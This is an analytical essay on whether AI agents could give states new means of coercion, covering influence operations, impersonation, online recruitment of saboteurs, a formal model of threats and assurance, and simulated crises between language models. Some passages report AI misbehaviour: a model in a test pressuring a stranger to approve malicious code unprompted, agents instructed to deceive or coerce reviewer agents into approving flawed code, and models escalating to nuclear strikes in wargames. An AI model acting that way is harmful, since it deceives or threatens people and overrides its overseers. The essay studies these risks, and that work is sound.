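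The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a rough test of AI persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that Republican groups bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertisements, yet Democrats did about four points better than polls had predicted in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasive conversations, because most of the money went on advertisements and many other things affect elections. Foreign campaigns did not do visibly better. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026) reports that three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles, although experts cautioned that some interference might not have come to light.

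### Influence operations in practice

The best-documented recent cases are a Russian and an Iranian operation that OpenAI described in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI rates such operations from one to six on the Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, only the sixth category involves a policy response or violence. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, got beyond the second category.

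The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had placed in the fifth category. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes what seems to have happened. Operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. He is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles hate him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one school's event, the Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

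Getting from a school in Peru to European politics is impressive, but it is far from changing policy. It also owed little to AI. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation attempt* adds that the operators asked the models to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for. A government that relied on such reports could easily overestimate its influence abroad.

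AI helped the Iranian operators more. They used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict with the United States and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR in a story carried by KJZZ that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but their likes, views and replies were typically in the single or double digits. OpenAI put the articles in category four and the comments in category two, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

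OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so it would miss a more careful operation that ran an open model on its own machines. Still, its cases suggest that writing was not the main obstacle. The Iranian articles did better than the comments because editors gave them access to real readers.

Taiwan's figures show how much effort a state can put into influencing people. Its National Security Bureau counted 2.16 million pieces of false or disputed information from China in 2024, up from 1.33 million the year before, and identified more than 28,000 fake accounts. Takagi reports that the bureau found another sharp increase in 2025. These figures don't measure how many people changed their minds. In January 2024, Taiwan's voters elected Lai Ching-te, the presidential candidate Beijing most opposed, though his party lost its parliamentary majority. Nobody knows what effect the Chinese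 campaign had on either result.

### Deceiving and frightening officials

If an attacker can influence the few people who make a decision, it does not need to persuade the public. It has to find out who those people are, what they read, whom they trust and what they fear, and then reach them with a false report, someone posing as a friend or a threat. The officials it reaches must also be able to persuade their colleagues.

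Agents should be good at researching the people a state wants to influence or recruit. They could read years of an official's speeches and work out which advisers matter, a job that once took an intelligence officer weeks. Contacting those people is harder. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes operators linked to China who posed as journalists and analysts to collect intelligence. They used ChatGPT to translate messages and analyse data, including a letter to an American senator about a nomination. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the letter.

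Impostors have already reached senior politicians. In September 2024, Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious and hung up after the caller asked oddly pointed questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. The following summer, someone using an AI-generated voice posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. Neither impostor is known to have changed a decision. The targets could check with the real person, and a minister who received an unexpected order to surrender a province would presumably do the same.

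An attacker might deceive an official more easily by confirming what the official already believes. Suppose a defence minister suspects that an ally will not send help, then receives a forged message that appears to come from the ally's embassy and says so. The minister may see no reason to check it. But the minister would still have to persuade cabinet colleagues who have their own sources, so the attacker might need to send consistent forgeries to several people.

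Other campaigns try to damage leaders' reputations. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user connected with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The same user had asked for help editing status reports on a wider set of covert operations. The user might still have got help from another model.

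States also intimidate officials openly, without AI. In October 2025, police in the Chinese city of Xiamen offered rewards for information about 18 officers in Taiwan's psychological warfare unit. Later that month, police in Chongqing opened an investigation into Puma Shen, a Taiwanese legislator, for alleged separatism. Shen stayed in politics. AI agents could send far more of these threats and make them much more personal, for instance by mentioning a child's school or an unpaid debt. But a frightened official can ask for protection, go public or resign, and a resignation would not help the attacker if the successor was more stubborn.

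### Saboteurs recruited online

Recruiting people to act inside the rival country takes far fewer converts than mass persuasion does. A campaign that won over one person in 10,000 would be useless in an election, but if it messaged 100,000 people, it would yield ten recruits, who could do a lot of damage as arsonists.

An AI recruiter first looks for people who need money or sympathise with the cause. It offers a small task, pays for it, and moves on to bigger ones. Any damage the recruit causes can coerce the target government only if officials notice it and connect it with something the foreign state wants.

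The early steps have worked repeatedly in Europe. In Poland, Russian handlers used the messaging service Telegram to recruit foreigners, who first put up leaflets and later hid cameras along railways that carried aid to Ukraine. A Polish court convicted 14 of them in December 2023. In March 2024, men working for Dylan Earl, a British drug dealer whom the Wagner Group had recruited over Telegram, set fire to a warehouse in east London that held goods bound for Ukraine. The fire did about £1 million of damage, and a court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

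In a third case, vandals blocked the exhaust pipes of more than 270 cars in Germany with foam before the 2025 election, and left stickers that implicated the Green Party's candidate for chancellor. Der Spiegel reported that one suspect said a Russian had promised €100 per car over a messaging app. The aim was apparently to turn motorists against the Greens, so the recruits were also part of an influence campaign.

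Seth Jones of CSIS counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024, using a broad definition that included sabotage and subversion. The public accounts of the Polish, British and German cases describe human handlers and give no sign that AI did the recruiting. Earl's contact on Telegram used the name Privet Bot, but British prosecutors treated the account as a front for people working for Wagner.

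AI has played some part in related schemes. The Chinese operators in KIOS's report claimed to use "social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources", but OpenAI found this claim in what looked like their own marketing materials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a deceptive employment scheme with the hallmarks of North Korean operations, in which core operators used automated prompts to write credible résumés at scale and apparent contractors used ChatGPT to apply for remote jobs. The Russian front organisation in Latin America hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these researchers produced much of the organisation's published research themselves.

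Current agents seem capable of doing all of the handlers' work. An agent could chat with hundreds of candidates in their own languages, assess who was serious, check a photograph of the finished job and send a payment in cryptocurrency. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 tried to pressure a stranger into approving malicious code, although no one had asked it to recruit people. The stranger refused, as most people would, but a recruiter that contacts enough candidates can succeed even if most of them refuse.

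A foreign state that recruits through AI agents risks contacting people who will inform on it. If one recipient in 1,000 told the police, 100,000 messages would produce 100 reports. Officers could then pose as recruits and study the agent. Cheap recruits are also unreliable. They film themselves, boast to friends and set fire to the wrong building. The foreign state might not mind losing them, but each trial gives the target government evidence and a reason to respond.

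The governments involved have mostly resisted. After Polish investigators blamed Russia for the fire that destroyed a large Warsaw shopping centre in May 2024, Poland closed the Russian consulate in Kraków. European governments continued to arm Ukraine. The attacks may have made some of them more cautious in private, but court records and counts of attacks cannot show this.

### Coercion, manipulation and hidden demands

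Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation works by deceiving them. A foreign government that argues its case under its own name is persuading readers, not manipulating or coercing them. If it publishes the same arguments under the names of invented journalists, it is manipulating readers, even if every argument is sound, because it deceives them about who is speaking and why.

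Deceiving an official is manipulation, and so is hiring researchers under a false identity. Threatening an official to get a concession is coercion. Paying someone to burn down a warehouse is a purchase, but the fire itself can be brute force, if the purpose is to destroy supplies, or coercion, if it comes with a demand and a believable promise to stop. Russia denies its involvement in sabotage in Europe, which may help it avoid retaliation but makes it hard to offer such a promise.

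The same act can also be coercion for one person and manipulation for another. Suppose an attacker blackmails a foreign minister into recommending that the country abandon an island. The attacker has coerced the minister but manipulated the rest of the cabinet, who do not see the harm to their colleague and take the recommendation for honest advice.

An attacker can coerce a government through its population without the population knowing that anyone has made a demand, as long as somebody in authority knows. The attacker could cut the power to several cities, let the public blame bad maintenance, and privately tell the prime minister what it wants. The public would press for power to be restored, and the prime minister would know that this depended on meeting the demand. The attacker would be relying on the prime minister to keep quiet, although publishing the demand might rally the country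 against the attacker.

A state could also spread pressure over many people. An editor might drop an article after a threat, a port manager might delay a military shipment, and a member of parliament might miss a vote. Each knowingly gives in to a small demand, but the country never debates the combined result. This is close to the campaign of hundreds of minor decisions that could count as a new form of coercion. It would require AI agents to keep pressure on many people for months without enough of them talking to each other to discover the campaign, and no public case comes close.

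If nobody in the country knows of any demand, the attacker may still get what it wants, but only by manipulation. A government that has knowingly accepted terms can weigh the consequences of breaking them, whereas voters who have been misled have accepted no terms, and they or their institutions may reverse the result when the deception comes out.

In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who opposed aid to Ukraine, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Romanian intelligence documents then described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok and suggested that a foreign state was involved. Russia denied interfering, and it remains unclear how many votes the campaign changed. The constitutional court annulled the election two days before the second round, and the authorities barred Georgescu from running in the new one. In May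 2025, Romanians elected Nicușor Dan, who supported Ukraine.

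## Turning disruption into concessions

An attacker that has caused blackouts and frightened officials still needs a threat to turn that disruption into concessions. For the threat to work, the target government must understand the demand, know who is making it, and believe that refusing will bring harm and that complying will prevent or end it. Lonergan adds that the attacker must know what the target values.

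A campaign run by agents could fall short on any of these. If the attacker hides its role, the government may treat a failing port as a technical fault. If it makes five demands through five channels, it may be unclear which one matters. Attackers most easily forget assurance, the promise to stop if the government complies. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to political scientist Reid Pauly's book on coercion, illustrates the need for assurance with the fool in *King Lear*. The fool is whipped whether he tells the truth, lies or keeps quiet, so he says whatever he likes.

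### A model of the target's choice

In a simple model, the target concedes if

(q_r − q_c)H > V + F

H is the harm the attacker threatens. The target believes this harm will happen with probability q_r if it refuses and q_c if it complies. V is the value of what the attacker demands, and F is the loss from further demands that giving in would invite.

A target that refuses expects to lose q_r × H. A target that complies gives up V, incurs a further loss F, and still expects to lose q_c × H. Under the formula, the target concedes if it expects to lose more by refusing.

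Suppose a state threatens to keep a rival's ports closed unless the rival leaves a disputed island. Let H = 100, q_r = 0.6, q_c = 0.1, V = 30 and F = 10. Complying reduces the rival's expected harm by (0.6 − 0.1) × 100 = 50, which is more than the 30 + 10 = 40 it loses by complying, so the rival leaves.

Now suppose the attacker used hidden agents and cannot show that they have gone. The rival thinks the ports have a 40% chance of failing even if it complies, so q_c is 0.4. Complying then saves it only 20, and it stays on the island. Even if the attacker raises H to 180, complying saves only 36, which is still less than the 40 the rival would lose by leaving. The harm would have to exceed 200 to win the concession, whereas 100 would be enough with a believable promise. At that original level of harm, the rival concedes as long as q_c is below 0.2, so the promise does not have to be perfect.

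The model treats a country as one person who calculates calmly, but real leaders also think about their own survival. A president who expects a coup after giving up the island will value it far more than the country does. Anger can have a similar effect. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) cites Robert Art's argument that compellence engages a target's passions more than deterrence does because it humiliates the target. A blackout that kills hospital patients adds to the harm, but it may also make any concession feel like a betrayal of the dead.

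In a divided government, each faction has its own version of the formula. A coalition might contain one party that would trade the island for working ports and another that would resign before agreeing to that. Governments also have more than two options. The target of a campaign by agents could stall, comply in part, or attack the other side's ports in return. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) shows that some standard bargaining results change when states can choose measures between war and peace, such as sanctions or cyberattacks. For example, a state that privately expects to do better in a war may be less likely to fight one.

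### How often threats work

Several researchers have counted how often coercion succeeds. Sechser collected cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened military force to back the demand. *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) covers attempts to coerce with air power, and *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) covers nuclear compellence. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, 1990), the standard early study of sanctions, assesses cases from 1914 onwards. Pauly cites three counts of American threats.

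| Count | What it covers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 210 military threats between states, 1918–2001 | 41% |
| Horowitz and Reiter | 53 attempts at air power coercion, 1917–1999 | 36% |
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 115 cases of economic sanctions, 1914–1990 | 35% |
| Downes and Glaser | Nuclear compellence | 30% |
| Pauly | American threats, by three different counts | 18%, 29% or 31% |

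The rates are similar but measure different things. Sechser counts a success only if the target voluntarily meets the main substance of the demand. By that standard, Iraq's expulsion from Kuwait in 1991 was a failure of coercion, because the United States and its allies got what they wanted by brute force. Horowitz and Reiter require the target to comply without being attacked, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013).

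Small changes in how cases are coded can also change the results substantially. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in the sanctions study and accepted only five, which would cut the success rate from 35% to 4%. He attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force.

A dispute over how often American threats work involved even fewer cases. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* found that they worked 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser disputed three of the successes among her eleven Cold War cases, and counting them as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27%. One of the three was the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in 1972. North Vietnam signed a peace agreement soon afterwards, but it had accepted virtually the same terms three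 months before the bombing, and it still conquered the South in 1975.

Some widely used data are unsuitable for this question. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, by Alexander Downes and Sechser, found that the crisis datasets scholars had relied on contained few threats of any kind, and that their measures of who won a crisis did not show whether a threat had worked. Compellence still usually fails in all the counts, but none of them covers threats by AI agents. Sechser's data also exclude vague or implied demands, so they could not include a campaign whose target never received clear terms.

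Studies of bombing are the most relevant to the kind of harm agents might do. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) concluded that air power coerces by attacking an enemy's military strategy, not its economy, people or leaders. Horowitz and Reiter also found that coercion worked more often against targets with greater military vulnerability and less often when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. Civilian vulnerability made no difference.

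War on the Rocks reports that scholars found Pape's four types of bombing campaign too mechanistic. An Air University essay also titled *Bombing to Win* observes that his results depend on counting a surrender that comes only after a decisive defeat as a failure of coercion. But the finding about civilians comes from two separate studies, and it counts against a plan to win by closing ports and cutting off power. Agents would probably coerce better by convincing a government that its army could not carry out its plans.

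### Why strong states often fail

Having far more agents than its rival may not make a state's threats work better. In Sechser's data, military superiority did not help. Challengers that outspent their targets on defence succeeded in 36% of cases, compared with 60% for those that spent less. Threats by nuclear-armed states against states without nuclear weapons succeeded only 18% of the time, while all other threats succeeded 46% of the time. *Standoffs*, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's later study of more than 200 threats, also found that nuclear weapons did not make states more successful at compelling others.

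These comparisons do not prove that strength causes failure, because strong states may choose harder cases. Strong states may also fail because they ask for more, which raises V. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses a formal model to show that military power encourages coercers to make riskier demands. Coercers ask for less when they think the target is determined, so coercion may work more often against determined targets.

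*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) uses F to explain some failures of coercion. A weak state that gives in to a powerful neighbour may expect further demands, so it resists to build a reputation for being difficult. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro) focuses on q_c. A powerful state's threats are easy to believe, but its promises not to demand more are harder to believe because it could easily break them.

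They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan, and threatened provocations against American forces if Washington refused. They varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam over other islands or had gone on to demand more.

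Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable but the promise less believable. A record of keeping the earlier bargain made the promise more believable. Participants were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the promise. This is good evidence that ordinary people reason about assurance, but it doesn't measure how much assurance would influence a cabinet in a real crisis.

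Pauly calls the trade-off the assurance dilemma. The steps that make a coercer's threat frightening can also make its promise harder to believe. In the earlier example, suppose a dramatic attack raises q_r from 0.6 to 0.8 but also raises q_c from 0.1 to 0.45. The target is now more certain that refusing will hurt, but it resists because complying saves it only 35.

His book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, applies this to Japan in 1941. The United States was restricting Japan's oil supply, about 80% of which came from America. Japan offered concessions in late August and early September, and Washington set new conditions. After further talks in November, it made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose to attack.

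In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid, or just over one in a thousand. The price was low, but victims had little reason to expect their files back if they paid, and the hackers made little effort to restore them. Criminal gangs often collect more when they supply working decryption keys. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that ransomware victims paid more than $1 billion in 2023.

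Some evidence casts doubt on the emphasis on assurance. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, which draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970, challenges theories about both reputation and assurances. Pauly himself reports that Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 because it feared an American attack, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Its concessions were only partial, however. Some assurance is clearly necessary, since a state has no reason to concede if the harm will come anyway, but a lack of assurance may not explain most failures of coercion.

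### What agents could change

Agents could tailor threats to individuals. An attacker that knows which minister has a secret debt, or which factory supports the prime minister's home town, can hurt decision-makers more with the same amount of damage, which raises H. The attacker may also find a version of its demand that the target minds less, which lowers V. But the attacker will still know the minister's secret next month, so q_c and F also rise.

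Agents could lower q_c in one case, when the demand concerns something hidden. Pauly argues that some targets refuse because conceding would reveal something new and invite punishment for it. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, the United States and Britain showed it intelligence they already had on its suppliers, so that it would have less to lose by admitting the rest. Agents that were good at finding secrets could supply intelligence for the same purpose.

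Agents could also adjust the pressure continuously. If a port recovers a little each time the government moves towards compliance, and slows again each time the government stalls, the government can see that its own conduct controls the harm. This should raise q_r and lower q_c, and it is probably the most promising of the changes. It works only if the government can tell the attacker's restraint from its own engineers' repairs.

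Adjustable pressure can also frighten a target into resisting. In 1941 President Roosevelt wanted to put a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then". He saw this as moderation, but the Japanese did not want to live under that threat.

Small, reversible harms lower H, so the attacker has to demand less. But the attacker can undo the damage, for example by returning control of a locked system, so compliance visibly brings relief and q_c falls. Suppose each small attack threatens a harm of 10, complying halves the risk, and F is 2. Complying then reduces the expected harm by 5, so the attacker can demand anything worth less than 3. It would need more than ten such concessions to get an island worth 30. By the fourth or fifth, the government would probably have noticed the pattern, and once F rose above 5, it would refuse even a trivial request.

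Finally, agents might let a state sustain pressure with little sacrifice. Chamberlain argues that threats requiring little sacrifice are weak, because a state that risks little by making them shows little determination. Sechser replies that an adversary has no reason to doubt a threat if carrying it out really does require so little. Sechser's reply is more convincing for agents, so making pressure easier to sustain raises q_r.

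It probably raises q_c and F as well. Pauly points out that scholars often take assurance for granted because punishment is expensive, so a coercer that gets its way should want to stop. A state has much less reason to call off agents that cost almost nothing to run than to end a naval blockade, which requires it to feed crews and repair ships. Lonergan expects autonomy and speed to make AI-backed threats more credible but reassurance harder, particularly if the target doubts that the attacker can recall its agents or halt the punishment in time.

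This suggests that agents would improve threats more than promises. An attacker would also need to show what it could do. In Sechser's data, half of the threats accompanied by a mobilisation or conspicuous military manoeuvres succeeded, compared with one in eight of the others. But an attacker that demonstrates its access to a network risks losing that access.

### Coercion between AI agents

If governments hand more decisions to AI agents, attackers could try to coerce the agents themselves. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested coercion, persuasion and deception between AI agents. In three of their five settings, one agent asked another to approve something that the second agent had grounds to reject under the rules, such as computer code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent which tactic to use. For coercion, they also gave it tools that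 could disrupt the reviewing agent's work or put a named person at greater risk of harm.

Coercion had the smallest and least consistent effect. Telling an agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. Coercion's effect was small partly because some models refused to make threats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 95% of the time. In runs where the agent tried the tactic and followed its instructions, coercion raised approvals by 15 points, still the smallest increase. In one setting, a review of privacy rules, coercion had no detectable effect.

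The reviewing agents approved 943 requests after a threat, but never gave the threat as their reason. When they rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had not affected their decision. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments accompanying the threats may have persuaded the reviewers, or may have given them a way to concede without losing face. The first explanation seems more likely, because models that made threats in almost every run did not win approval more often than a model that almost never made them.

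In another setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time. The first agent got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs when it used coercion, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly, but up to 44.7% of the negotiations ended with no meeting. When it used deception, it got its preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended with no meeting.

The experiment provides little evidence about how governments respond to threats, because the reviewing agents had written rules to apply and no voters, territory or careers to protect. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that their coercive tools assumed poorly designed oversight. The results are more useful for predicting how an attacker might treat a port or a military staff that relied on agents. The attacker would probably do better to feed the agents false information than to threaten them, which fits Schelling's observation that an unmanned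 vehicle cannot be bullied off the road. Only the people in charge could then make a political concession, and they might not know that anything was wrong.

### Proving restraint

An attacker can try to make its promises more believable. Pauly recommends tying each demand to its own punishment, so that meeting one demand brings some relief even while others remain in dispute. An attacker could, for example, restore power in return for a ceasefire and reopen the ports in return for a withdrawal. He also advises coercers to control anyone else who might continue the punishment. For a state using AI agents, these others could be allies, criminals who have copied its tools, or the company that runs its models.

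The survey about China suggests that a record of restraint also helps. But a state that always denies its cyber operations cannot easily build such a record, because other governments never learn which attacks it stopped or why.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a more extreme version of the problem, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a future AI-based superiority to threaten their survival. Spending money on a gesture of goodwill would prove little, because a state that planned to cheat would gain even more from being trusted than an honest one, so it would also be willing to pay. A public promise works only if breaking it would hurt the state that made it, and a state far enough ahead might not care what others thought.

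Patell and Guest see more potential in escrow, in which a state deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits the deposit if it breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country able to seize or destroy them, while continuing to use them remotely. Patell and Guest recognise that somebody would have to decide how much to deposit and when to return it, and that a powerful state might take its deposit back by force. Their more speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that automatically destroys or locks important American assets if it detects an American first strike.

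Escrow could work for a smaller bargain between an attacker and its target. The attacker could deposit $5 billion and forfeit it to the target if the target's ports fail again within a year. The attacker would then have a reason to find and remove its own agents. But ports also fail because of storms, bad software and unrelated criminals, so the two sides would need a judge they both trusted to determine the cause. The target might also be tempted to stage a failure to collect the money.

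Inspection has a similar weakness. Patell and Guest note that a rival would have to verify both that the AI systems it knows about are safe and that there are no others. Likewise, an attacker can list the 40 agents it placed in a network and help remove them, but it cannot easily prove that it placed no others. But partial assurance can be enough. In the earlier example, the attacker only has to reduce q_c from 0.4 to below 0.2, and several imperfect measures together might do that.

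### Informational coercion

Some writers use the word coercion more broadly. In *Informational Coercion and the Defense of Democracy*, published in Military Strategy Magazine, the retired Argentine officer Gonzalo Javier Rubio Piñeiro (2026) applies it to digital manipulation that limits what democratic governments can do. Such campaigns can make a decision politically harder, divide the public, or weaken a government's will. He argues that Russia prepared its seizure of Crimea in 2014 with weeks of messages that eroded local trust in Kyiv. Before the 2022 invasion, Europeans heard that sanctions would ruin them, that Ukraine's government was illegitimate, and that NATO had caused the crisis.

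Most of this is manipulation under the definitions used here, because the messages made no demand and offered no way to stop the harm. Russia took Crimea with soldiers, which was brute force. But manipulation can help a threat by changing how the target sees the bargain. Europeans will expect more harm if they believe that opposing Russia will leave them freezing in winter, and ending support for Ukraine will seem a smaller concession if they come to think the country is not worth supporting.

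In 2022 this did not stop the European Union from imposing sanctions, helping to arm Ukraine, and restricting the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Rubio Piñeiro does not measure how much the messages changed any government's decision, so his examples show an intention to influence governments more clearly than they show success.

For defence, he proposes combining regulation, action by online platforms, public education and international cooperation, with legal oversight so that governments do not damage the freedoms they are protecting. He thinks officials should judge their success by how long a society takes to recover from a hostile campaign, rather than by how many posts they remove. Recovery time would also matter to a coercer, because a threat to divide a country is much weaker if the country has recovered from such campaigns before.

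### Old coercion or a new form

The best argument that agents could create a new form of coercion starts with individuals. Suppose an attacker threatens to expose a port manager's gambling debts unless the manager delays a military shipment by a day. Exposure would do the manager 20 units of harm. The manager thinks exposure has a 90% chance of happening after a refusal and a 20% chance after compliance, so complying reduces the expected harm by 14. The delay mostly harms the country, so V is only 3 for the manager, and F is 5. The manager complies because 14 is more than V + F, which is 8.

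If agents threatened thousands of people in similar positions this way, the delays could leave a government unable to defend an island that it would never have agreed to give up. Schelling's account, in which a government weighs a threat and chooses, does not fully describe this case, because individuals would have given in without the state making a decision.

The opposing argument is that every part of the campaign is familiar. Spies have long used blackmail, and blockades pressure a whole population. The combination also has a precedent in organised crime. A mafia can extort shopkeepers, dockers and officials one at a time until it controls much of a city, without the council voting to surrender. Agents might let a foreign state do this faster and in more places. If the delayed shipments then let the state seize the island, it has coerced the managers but taken the island by brute force.

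The second argument is stronger on the present evidence. Agents would change what a target stands to gain or lose, but a government would still give in only if complying left it better off, and it would find that harder to believe when the attackers are hidden, cheap to run and persistent. Agents do offer new means of coercion and new targets. Coercing thousands of people separately is the most plausible candidate for a new way of producing consent, but there is no public case of a state winning a major concession this way. In a convincing case, many officials would yield to coordinated threats, a government would accept the combined result, and that result would survive after the campaign became public.

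## Conflict between states that both have agents

A target with its own agents could repair its ports faster and also close the attacker's ports. Each government would then be both making and receiving threats. Whether either could win would depend on how both reacted to rising pressure and on whether one could stay far enough ahead to finish its campaign before the other caught up.

### Simulated crises between AI models

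There is no public case of two governments fighting mainly through agents, so the closest evidence comes from games in which language models play governments. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was changed knew this was an accident.

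In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefields. Over 329 turns, a model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing less extreme nuclear options.

No model ever chose any of the eight options on the menu for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. This is the most important finding for coercion. The models did sometimes become less violent, but the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack, and only 18% of the time after nuclear weapons were used.

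Payne also found that believable threats could speed up a conflict. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and they crossed the nuclear threshold by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The difference probably depended on what each side believed the other would do.

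GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models, but six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. This complicates coercing a state that relies on such models, because compellence needs a deadline and in these games deadlines made the most restrained model dangerous. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may account for part of the change in its behavior.

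In a larger study, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American efforts to acquire Greenland. They played 3,604 games and made 108,120 choices. All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The United States acquired the island peacefully in only 1.9% of what Adl and Williams call clean games, and only three models ever achieved this. Framing the dispute around coercion also halved the chance of a peaceful outcome.

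When English-language prompts instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation fell almost to its usual level. A government could therefore make its agents more cautious by changing their instructions, but an opponent who tampered with those instructions might make them more reckless.

The real dispute over Greenland also produced resistance. In 2025, while President Trump was pressing to acquire the island, Denmark committed 42 billion kroner, about $6 billion, to defending the Arctic and North Atlantic. The spending partly answered Washington's complaint that Denmark neglected Greenland's defence, but it did not bring the United States closer to owning the island.

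Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, ran a few strategy scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had the models react to one another's moves, and discussed the results with them. The trials suggested to him that AI strategists would make dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage, while their governments struggled to follow. Even models that recognised the danger of escalation could drift towards conflict one countermove at a time. Mazarr calls this evidence "admittedly anecdotal", and it is best read as a description of how escalation might develop.

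### How people escalate

None of these games can show how often real crises would escalate. Payne's scenarios gave the models strong reasons to fight. In some, a player that backed down could lose its allies or miss an opportunity that might not come again. Every game had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. The models had none of the voters, colleagues or children that human leaders worry about. All three models now have successors, which might play differently.

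Experiments with people suggest different causes of escalation. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, reviewed this evidence for a 2026 book edited by the historian Hal Brands. She concludes, as quoted in Alnajar's review of the book, that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence."

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on a wargame with 580 players. Some teams learned that their nuclear command network was vulnerable to hacking, and some had a way into their opponent's network. Players who feared for their own network did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who trusted their hacking tools too much and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams with a vulnerable network were also more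 inclined to delegate or automate the decision to launch.

Agents could encourage this kind of overconfidence. A commander whose agents report access to every important network in a rival country may expect a quick victory, even though much of that access could disappear as soon as fighting starts. Agents could also provoke anger, since an attacker that coerces by punishment has to hurt people or threaten to.

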